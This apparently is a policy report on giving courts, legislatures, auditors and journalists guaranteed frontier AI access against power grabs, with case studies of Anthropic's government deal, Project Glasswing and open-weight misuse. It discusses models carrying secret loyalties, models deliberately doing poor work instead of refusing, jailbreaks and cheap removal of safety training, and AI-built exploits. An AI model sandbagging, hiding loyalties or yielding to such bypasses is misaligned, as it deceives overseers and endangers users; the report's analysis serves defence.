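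## Guaranteed access for courts, legislatures, auditors and journalists

Guaranteed access doesn't require publishing the weights, so it doesn't hand the model to people who will misuse it. It could also help sooner than launch-day publication, because a developer could let a court use a model that is still internal. If the court got each model on the same day as the developer's own staff, it would be ready about three months later, using the earlier assumption about preparation time. It would take seven months with launch-day publication, and 11 to 17 if the court waited for other developers' open models. In the earlier example, where a president fills the constitutional court with loyalists in month six, the judges would have about three months to use the model before then.

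### Who should receive which capability

Forethought compares two risks that depend on how many people can use a dangerous capability. Coup risk is the chance that somebody uses it to seize power, and proliferation risk is the chance that terrorists or foreign adversaries get hold of it.

If only one actor has the capability, coup risk is very high, and Forethought strongly recommends against this. A government that worried only about terrorists might well choose it, since one user is easy to guard. If several independent bodies have access, each can use the capability to check the others, and the number of people who might leak it is still small. If everyone has access, nobody has an exclusive advantage, but terrorists also have the capability.

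Forethought thinks that withholding a capability from everyone works only if nobody can circumvent the model's guardrails, which are the training and monitoring that make it refuse certain requests. The model may still have the capability, so anyone who got around the guardrails would be the only person able to use it.

The case for guaranteed access is that the first few independent recipients greatly reduce coup risk and add little proliferation risk. The recipients must be independent in practice, because five agencies whose heads the president can fire at will provide protection closer to that of one independent recipient than that of five.

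Forethought would give different capabilities to different people. It would not share military capabilities widely, but several government bodies in the legislature and the executive would oversee their development and use. Private companies would need government supervision to research weapons that could enable a coup. A factory for general-purpose drones would also need oversight if its owner could quickly and discreetly convert it to make weapons. A legislative committee could therefore inspect a weapons programme without getting a copy of the AI that designs the weapons.

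Cyber capabilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI developers and in the armed forces, and to the organisations that oversee developers. Others would get them once those defenders had patched the most important systems. Anthropic is trying a similar order with its Mythos model. Anyone who finds a flaw in order to fix it could secretly exploit it instead, so several parties would log and review even defensive use. A newspaper would get access late, although a usurper might want to break into its network early.

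The developer's employees and outside auditors would share AI that can do AI research, so that nobody could use it to give models secret loyalties that others couldn't detect. No team or small group of executives should have much stronger research AI than everyone else, whether through better models or more computing power. Some legitimate work, such as testing a model without guardrails, looks the same as sabotage. Forethought suggests having several people approve such work beforehand, or having reviewers later compare the logs with each employee's official duties.

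Courts, legislatures and newspapers would benefit most from strategy capabilities, which include political planning, forecasting, persuasion and the work that lawyers and officials do. Forethought would make these capabilities public wherever possible, because it thinks wide sharing is unlikely to be catastrophic. If a developer kept them closed, trusted actors should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. These actors could include the company's board and many of its employees, auditors and regulators, politicians from several parties, trusted foreign governments, journalists, academics and civil society groups. If they couldn't use the model, they should at least be able to see how others were using it.

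Equal access requires enough computing power as well as the same model. Forethought notes that a few people can keep an advantage in strategy to themselves if they control the computing power needed for the best results. A guarantee would therefore need to cover the amount of computing power, for example by promising an oversight committee a fixed share of whatever the executive uses.

Forethought's list of trusted actors includes the executive and the legislature but not the courts. Hadshar, however, told 80,000 Hours that she would especially like the legislature and the judiciary to have excellent AI systems, and investigative journalists to have the best models for finding out what is done in secret. She is more confident about these aims than about any particular way of achieving them.

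Monitoring how these institutions use AI can expose their confidential work. Someone reading the logs can identify a newspaper's sources or see a court's ruling before the judge issues it. An executive that helped with the monitoring would learn which investigations threatened it. Nobody outside the institution needs to see the logs of ordinary reading and drafting. Some monitoring seems unavoidable for hacking tools, but an auditor who doesn't answer to the executive could hold those logs.

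### Claude for all three branches

In August 2025, Anthropic offered the US government something close to this kind of scheme. According to *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025), the executive, legislature and judiciary could get a year of access to its frontier models for $1, along with technical help and updates as new capabilities came out. Anthropic wanted to speed up government use of AI and did not mention power grabs.

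The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, made the deal with Anthropic. Executive agencies could order Claude through GSA's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, but GSA (2025) told judicial and legislative bodies to use their own purchasing channels. Approval for members of Congress and the judiciary was still pending when the deal was announced, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic offers Claude AI to federal agencies for $1* (2025). The executive branch could therefore start using Claude before the other two branches, although the offer was meant for all three.

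By February 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months to remove it from military platforms, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported.

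GSA ended the $1 deal the same day, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). It also removed Anthropic from its catalogue, which GSA says some state and local bodies can use too. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, told Reuters that ending the deal made Claude unavailable to all three branches of government through GSA's contracts (Republic World, 2026).

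Congress and the courts had no part in the dispute, but they lost the offer because the executive branch and Anthropic disagreed over the executive's own use of Claude. Gruenbaum's statement covered only GSA's contracts, so a court might still have been able to buy Claude directly, presumably for much more than $1. The Senate approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for its own use but not Claude, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*, though this doesn't prove the president's order was the reason.

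The effects on executive agencies were quick. FedScoop reported that the health department, which had given Claude to all its staff in December, told them it was disabling the service but would keep their user history. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the time being, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. GPT-4.1 was more than ten months old by then. OpenAI had released a stronger model, o3, in the same week as GPT-4.1, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released that January, scored above o3. An institution that suddenly loses its main supplier may end up with a weaker model than if it had kept a recent open model ready.

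On 26 March, a federal court in California paused the president's order, and GSA (2026) said it was restoring Anthropic's products. The interruption had lasted 27 days. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, a judge later ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, and barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government.

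The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under a separate rule, and won the court case over that label by two votes to one on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for defence work. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves American businesses open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A supplier that kept serving a court against a president's wishes would also worry about being punished, and might stop before anyone ordered it to.

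Twenty-seven days is fast for a lawsuit, and in a gradual power grab a legislature could probably wait that long. But it would be far too slow in a crisis like the one in Seoul, when the National Assembly voted down martial law in 157 minutes. The remedy also came from independent judges, so it would not be available to a legislature whose president had already captured the courts.

The February order went to Anthropic's customers, but the Commerce Secretary's order of June 2026, which led to the suspension of Fable 5, went to the company. A court with its own contract and budget has some protection against an order to government customers, because a president ordinarily has no authority over what judges buy. The contract doesn't protect the court if the government orders the supplier to stop. Contracts with two suppliers would help if the order named only one of them, but if both are in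 the same country, their government could order both to stop.

Access can also end without a dispute when a contract expires. Anthropic extended the $1 deal only to the end of October 2026. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that as that date approached, the health department, which had disabled Claude in February, planned to buy it without competitive bidding. GSA then agreed to new terms with no minimum purchase and a 40% discount on usage-based prices, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Analysts cited in that article warn that such pricing makes costs hard to predict.

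This is worse for an oversight committee than for an ordinary office, because the committee needs far more AI in a crisis. If it normally reads 50,000 pages a month and suddenly receives two million, reading them would use up more than three years of its reading budget. A guarantee should include an emergency reserve that the executive cannot refuse to fund.

### Guarantees that are harder to break

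A commercial contract is the weakest way to guarantee access. A legislature could instead create a statutory right by requiring developers to serve certain institutions. A developer could also install a copy of the closed weights on an institution's own hardware, or put the weights in escrow by leaving an encrypted copy with third parties who release it under agreed conditions. Companies already use escrow for ordinary software so that customers can get the source code if a supplier goes bankrupt.

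| Form | Who can cut it off | How fast | What thieves could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract | The company, or an executive that gives orders to the company or the customer | Hours, or on the expiry date | Documents that the institution sends to the company, but no extra copy of the weights |
| Statutory right | The legislature by repeal; an executive or a company that breaks the law | Hours if someone breaks the law, usually longer for repeal | The same as with a contract |
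| Copy on the institution's hardware | Anyone who can seize the machines or cut their power; the developer can stop updates | Hours for a raid; months for the model to become outdated | A complete copy of the weights at every site |
| Weights in escrow | Enough keyholders to block release; the developer can stop depositing new models | At once if they refuse | An encrypted copy, useless without enough keys |

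A statute could require any developer that serves the executive to offer the courts and the legislature the same models on the same day. The requirement would cover the 30-day preview that the US government can now get, and could also cover internal models. An executive could still break the law, and the court or legislature denied access would still have to wait for a judge, but it would have a stronger case. In 2026 Anthropic went to court and won in California because the government had punished its speech. A legislative committee with a statutory right to access could sue regardless of what the company had said or done. The company could also cite the statute when it refused an order to cut the committee off.

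Journalists are harder to cover by law, because someone has to decide who counts as a journalist. A ministry that accredits newspapers can also revoke their accreditation. The law could give the decision to a body that the executive doesn't appoint, or give access to any organisation that meets a published test. A group that forms during a power grab might still have to wait for approval.

A local copy of the model is the best protection against an order to the supplier to cut off access. Nobody can switch it off remotely unless the developer has built in a lock that requires regular permission for the model to keep running. A hostile executive would have to send people into a courthouse or newsroom to take the machines, which is slower and much more visible than sending a letter to a company. The copy would gradually become outdated after a cut-off, but it only has to stay useful for the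 four to ten months until open-weight models match it.

The drawback is that the weights could be stolen. If each site has a 1% chance per year of theft, and the risks are independent, the chance that the weights are stolen from at least one of 20 sites is about 18% a year. The risk per site might be higher for newspapers, which rarely have the security of an AI company. A thief who kept the weights secret would have a frontier model that most of the public did not, and could remove its safeguards. Some chips can keep the weights encrypted except while the model is running, which would make them harder to steal. But if those chips needed the developer's approval to start, the developer would again have a remote off-switch.

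Escrow needs fewer copies. The developer could encrypt one copy of the model and split the key among five organisations, so that any three could decrypt it together. An attacker would have to get key parts from three organisations to steal the model, and a usurper would have to stop three from cooperating to block its release. If two were enough to decrypt it, a usurper would have to stop four, but an attacker would need key parts from only two. Some keyholders could be in other countries, out of reach of a domestic order.

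A court still could not use the weights until the keyholders had met, agreed to release them and loaded them onto machines ready to run them. This might take days with trained staff and a standby server, but without them it could take the usual months of preparation. Escrow also needs a clear trigger that is easy to check, such as "a supplier has cut off the court without a judge's permission". If the trigger were "a power grab has begun", it would have been hard to decide on any particular day whether Venezuela had met it.

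Institutions can combine these forms of access. A supreme court could use a closed model under a statutory right of access, keep an open-weight model on its own server for the first hours after a cut-off, and rely on escrow if the cut-off lasted longer. A small newspaper might manage only a contract and a downloaded model.

### Access that gets worse without notice

A supplier could make a court's AI give worse answers without cutting off the service, which would be harder for the court to notice than losing access. In 2026 Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade some responses when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system, according to Konwinski. Many researchers objected that the company was changing the model's behaviour without telling users, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks the company's deeper mistake was to assume that the decision was its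 to make.

The policy was aimed at competitors, but a company that can detect one kind of user can probably detect others, including courts and newspapers. It could give a newspaper weaker answers whenever reporters asked about a particular ministry, and the reporters might conclude only that the model was bad at the subject. The Pentagon had a related fear about its supplier, Anthropic. Huamani reports that the majority in the September ruling accepted that the department had reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model performing national security work. A court that depends on one company has at least as much reason to worry, because it has much less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

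A model might also do worse work even if no one told it to. Its training could lead it to make a poor attempt at certain tasks instead of openly refusing them. An auditor could run into this when asking a model to help break into a system or write examples of forged evidence.

A busy committee would be unlikely to notice a moderate drop in quality without testing for it. Suppose a model gets 90% of items right in ordinary work but only 84% in an audit. If the items were independent, the auditor would need about 500 ordinary items and 500 audit items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

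An institution could check whether a supplier was singling it out for worse answers by sending the same tasks through its normal account and through one the supplier can't link to it. If the anonymous account consistently got better answers, the supplier would need to explain why. Giving the same tasks to a second company's model would also help, although the answers might differ only because the models have different strengths.

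A local copy prevents the supplier from weakening the model later, but it keeps any reluctance the model learned in training. Forethought would also require developers to show users the model's specification, which describes how the developer intends the model to behave. This would make a secret policy harder to defend once someone discovered it, but it wouldn't reveal a reluctance the developer never intended.

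### Could the watchdogs seize power themselves?

Hadshar raised an objection to this whole approach in her 80,000 Hours interview. Some safeguards may only shift the chance of seizing power from one actor to another. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to stage a coup, but easier for officials to abuse their position. Audits for secret loyalties have the same problem, because the auditors would remove any shutdown mechanism that a well-meaning company had hidden in case a government tried to misuse its systems. Tools that help citizens coordinate could also help people plan a coup.

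She doesn't think there is a robust answer to whether governments or companies are more trustworthy. People who fear government incompetence may prefer a company, and people who care about representation and existing legal limits may prefer the government. She says safeguards have to balance each other, and compares designing them to framing the US Constitution. The framers added checks, asked who would control the people doing the checking, and eventually had a system they considered balanced. She also points out that many people now have a little power each, and if AI made it easy for them to coordinate, the majority might become stronger than it has ever been.

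This reply works better for some forms of help than for others. Forethought considers a proposal to have government AI systems follow a committee's interpretation of the law whenever the law is unclear. If the systems deferred completely, the committee could stage a coup itself. Courts can't do this today because people would ignore a sufficiently unreasonable ruling. For example, if a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, the army would be unlikely to support it.

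Unlike a court that can command the government's AI systems, a court that uses AI to read files still needs other people to carry out its rulings. It also has no soldiers, unlike the rival forces that rulers have used against coups. Guaranteed access should therefore come without any authority over the executive's systems. The exception might be a power to veto unlawful orders, which Forethought suggests a court could have over large groups of autonomous weapons. This would let the court stop an army from acting but not direct it.

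The bigger danger may be inside the legislature. If the majority leader controls the AI accounts, a majority party that is helping a president take power can use a frontier model while the opposition has none. Forethought wants access for people from multiple parties, and a good guarantee would go further by giving each party its own accounts and share of computing power, with logs the other parties can't read. The same applies to a court with a captured chief justice, where the dissenting judges would need the model most.

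## Project Glasswing: a trial of giving defenders early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that about 50 organisations could use a frontier model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to protect software from hackers, and Anthropic did not mention power grabs in the announcement. But the programme is the closest thing so far to a real trial of prepositioning, because a developer picked defenders, gave them a stronger model than most attackers could get, and published some of the results.

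### How the programme began

The model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in its system card, the safety document it publishes with each major model, that it spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage its own systems before opening that version to staff on 24 February. In tests, the model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers worried most about the model's ability to turn such flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic decided against a general release, although its formal safety policy did not require this.

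Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 unnamed others that build or maintain critical software also had access. They could use the model only for defensive security work, on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised a public report within 90 days. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so some must have started in March.

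The UK's AISI tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, tested in May, finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved simulation in 3 of 10. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

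The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the press accepted Anthropic's account too easily. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. AISI's results do show a real advance in a different skill, carrying out attacks, but even there Anthropic may not have been far ahead of its nearest rival. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, substantially exceeded that trend.

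### How much time defenders gained

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---:|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Glasswing, with about 50 partners | 42 |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more partners | 98 |
| 9 June | Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, goes on general release | 105 |
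| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 253 |

The June release did not give hackers the same cyber capabilities as the partners. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model available to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), but its safeguards passed requests about cybersecurity to an older model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

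Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model AISI has rated comparable to Mythos 5 in hacking. Mythos 5 was an improvement on the preview, so another open model, perhaps GLM-5.3, may have matched the preview a little earlier. Kimi K3 had not matched the preview, since it completed fewer steps of the simulated attack. The first partners therefore had a head start of up to seven months from the announcement, plus the weeks of use before it. This is close to Epoch's estimate of the average cyber lag. The organisations that joined in June had five months at most.

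Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot published one five months later, so defenders who had planned around the early end of that range would have been a month late.

The dates also give better evidence about internal leads than those for o3, because Anthropic published the date when its staff began using the model. For ordinary work such as reading and drafting, Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model 15 weeks before the public did. The four-month internal lead assumed earlier looks about right here, although Fable 5 was a later model than the one the staff had in February.

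### Finding flaws was the easy part

Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The model also did work closer to auditing than to hacking when it helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

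Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Security researchers checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 of them to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. That is 14% of the serious flaws reported and about 2% of those the scan had probably found.

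Anthropic gave three explanations. Many reports were still recent, and software makers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The 90 days for the flaws reported by 22 May ran out in August, more than two months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so maintainers at least had a chance to fix those flaws first.

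Schneier found the small number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. It also published digital fingerprints of some findings, which will let others check later that it had them in April but don't help anyone judge the total now. The figures for open-source software are more convincing because outside firms did most of the checking, while the figure of 10,000 depends on what partners told Anthropic.

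Companies that repaired their own code fixed flaws faster, even with a weaker model. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The same could easily happen with institutions that check power. An oversight committee that has a frontier model but nobody free to follow up thousands of leads might get less done than one with an older model and enough investigators.

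### Who was left out

None of the named partners was a court, a legislature or a news organisation, but Anthropic has not named most of the roughly 200 participants, and some of those may be. The June group came mainly from critical infrastructure, including power, water, healthcare and communications, and from makers of widely used software. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and for most of the June group it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A supreme court would probably not qualify on that basis, however important it was in a constitutional crisis.

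The US executive branch had much better access. The National Security Agency was among the unnamed early users, according to Slashdot's *NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos Despite Blacklist*, which relays reporting by Axios. The Pentagon was also using Mythos to look for flaws while it officially treated Anthropic as a supply chain risk. But access was uneven. CISA, the civilian agency that defends federal networks, reportedly did not have the model in May.

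Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the two companies gave classified briefings to House committee staff in April. On 13 May, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a live demonstration, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Several leading members, including the committee's top Democrat, could not attend. Those who did asked Anthropic whether the federal government was using Mythos. A legislature that has to ask a company which agencies use its model is badly placed to check those agencies, and watching a demonstration doesn't let its staff test the model. There is no sign that any court received a briefing or demonstration.

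Among allied governments, Britain had access through AISI from the start, but the European Union had to ask for months. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank wanted access because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use, and no European institution could see the findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

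Anthropic agreed in principle to admit ENISA at the end of May. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that the two sides still had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems. The US export order in June then cut ENISA off. ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after the launch and eight weeks before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release.

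Anthropic's delay may have ended because the Commission gained power in August to enforce the EU's AI law. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission's spokesman had said beforehand that it would use this power to get access if needed. But The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether this ended the delay. Anthropic had also already agreed in principle before the law applied.

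Organisations without access still got the fixes others made to shared software such as Firefox, but they probably got none for systems that few others use. Election offices have a similar problem. Tech Policy Press's *AI didn't create the election infrastructure problem* argues that the technical weakness of their systems has received less money and attention than other threats to elections. Election offices would probably have needed engineers as well as access.

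### One company as gatekeeper, then two

Glasswing is a useful precedent because defenders got to work before the capability spread. But it also left one private company, Anthropic, to decide by its own criteria which organisations mattered enough to protect and which it could trust. An organisation that it rejected had no independent body to appeal to. Even if Anthropic chose well, the next developer with such a model might choose badly, or favour its customers and political allies.

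The main argument in Anthropic's favour is speed. Its partners were working within about six weeks of first internal use, while ENISA's negotiations took months. A public body that had to agree on criteria first might have missed much of the seven months. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best suited to this work. In October, it moved Glasswing's members into an expanded verification programme, which security teams can apply to join. This is fairer than relying on invitations, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

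The White House soon gained a say in who got access. In late April it opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing power was a constraint. Meanwhile, White House officials were drafting guidance that would let federal agencies get around the Pentagon's blacklist and use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two sides settled the dispute through talks within about five weeks, and Anthropic added 150 organisations instead of 70.

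The export order of 12 June was much harsher. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Lawmakers from both parties asked what analysis officials had done before imposing the controls, according to The Washington Post.

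Some early partners, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the older preview throughout, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. When Anthropic announced its return, the remaining Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, were still waiting for Mythos 5.

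As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated government partners more early access to its strongest models, help from its technical staff, and significant computing power for testing and research. All the offices and agencies it said it had worked with were in the executive branch. This makes sense for finding dangerous flaws, but it widens the executive's head start over Congress and the courts.

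### When the threat comes from inside

A programme against outside hackers can assume that the developer wants the defence to work. That assumption is less safe when the threat is someone at the company or in the government that regulates it. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws itself. Its staff had the model for weeks before outsiders did, and the 24-hour review in February tested how the model behaved rather than what a dishonest executive might do with it.

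AI hacking ability could make a power grab easier because a small group would need fewer specialists who might refuse to help. If the armed forces came to depend on autonomous systems, the group might also disable or take over enough of those systems at a critical moment to keep loyal forces from intervening.

Glasswing offers some protection against this, because a patch works against Anthropic's executives and the NSA as well as outside hackers. An insider planning to use a flaw would leave it out of the reports to software makers, but partners with their own access could still find it. This is a strong reason to give defenders the model itself, not only a list of the flaws the developer found.

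The protection is limited to software, though. The preview's terms would not have let an oversight committee use it to trace suspicious payments, or a newspaper use it to study leaked files. Both could use Fable 5 for these tasks from June, except while the export order was in force. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, even a newspaper that qualified for a Mythos model to secure its network would normally have to let Anthropic keep its data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This would be awkward if its reporters were investigating Anthropic.

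Glasswing also depended on Anthropic announcing that Mythos existed. A chief executive planning a power grab would have no reason to do that, and a president could order a company to keep quiet. Defenders could then spend the whole internal lead unaware that they needed to prepare. To prevent this, a rule would have to require developers to tell independent institutions about a new capability when internal use begins. For Mythos, that was six weeks before the announcement.

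## What early release costs in misuse

Project Glasswing could give defenders a head start only because Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private. If the company had published them in April, criminals would have had the model on the same day as the Linux Foundation. Some of the criminals' targets would have been courts and newspapers, so early release would have harmed some of the institutions it is supposed to help.

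### Why downloaded models are easier to misuse

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The method also worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service for customising its models. OpenAI can monitor how people use that service and close their accounts, whereas a developer that has published its weights can't see who is running the model or for what.

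A developer can't repair an open model after releasing it, because open weights come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 after researchers got past its safeguards, but Z.ai can't add one to the copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines.

Most people who misuse an open model don't have to remove its safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional team can remove them once and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download and run. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, found thousands of these altered models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, the open model OpenAI released in 2025.

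A criminal can use the largest models without buying hardware by paying a host by the token, just as an oversight committee can. Hosts could watch for abuse and turn such customers away, although Epoch's recent hacking experiment suggests that they rarely do. Tse and colleagues think the cost of hardware limits misuse of these models to well-resourced groups, but that is right only for criminals who want a private copy. Kimi K3, for example, needs a server costing more than half a million dollars.

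### From a Firefox fix to an attack

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. Security engineers call this interval the patch gap. Anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack people still using the old version, but this used to take a lot of time and expertise. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it alone.

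The model had up to 48 hours for each Firefox version and only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacker could read files on a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page. On an investigative reporter's laptop, those files might name the newspaper's sources.

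The $1,000 doesn't include the cost of setting up the experiment. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or at least $17,000 for each version. The first criminals to try this would pay some of that, but they could reuse their setup. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after Epoch spent around $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. Their work helped defenders a little, because the attacks on the newest Firefox versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which they reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

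Closed models can do this kind of work too. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches, and that its public models could build some with their safeguards turned off. This doesn't mean GLM-5.3 is better, because Anthropic counted individual patches and required the exploit to run the attacker's code, while Epoch counted whole releases and required it only to read a file. The more important difference is that Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

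Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 for what they described as a security exercise, though their actions otherwise looked just like a real attack. Neither the companies that served the model nor its own training blocked them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that none of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch's experience supports their findings about GLM-5.3. They also acknowledge that defenders can use the model to secure their own systems.

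The patch gap makes it harder to give defenders a head start. Each fix from a programme like Glasswing also shows attackers where to look, and publishing the weights would let many more people use that information while volunteer maintainers worked through their backlog. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to exploit a fix, so a court that installs updates once a month would be exposed most of the time.

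### What criminals have done so far

Criminals quickly took an interest in capable open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions.

On 3 November, Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents could come within months (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, with over a thousand patches in a month for the core of Linux alone, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

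Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining automated security-testing tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to models on company servers, so some of these attacks would have happened even if nobody had published any weights.

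The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reports that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster, with tools that gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is the best evidence that the misuse of open models has been manageable so far. It is less reassuring for a small newspaper with nobody in charge of security, since AI makes it easier to attack targets that were once hardly worth the effort.

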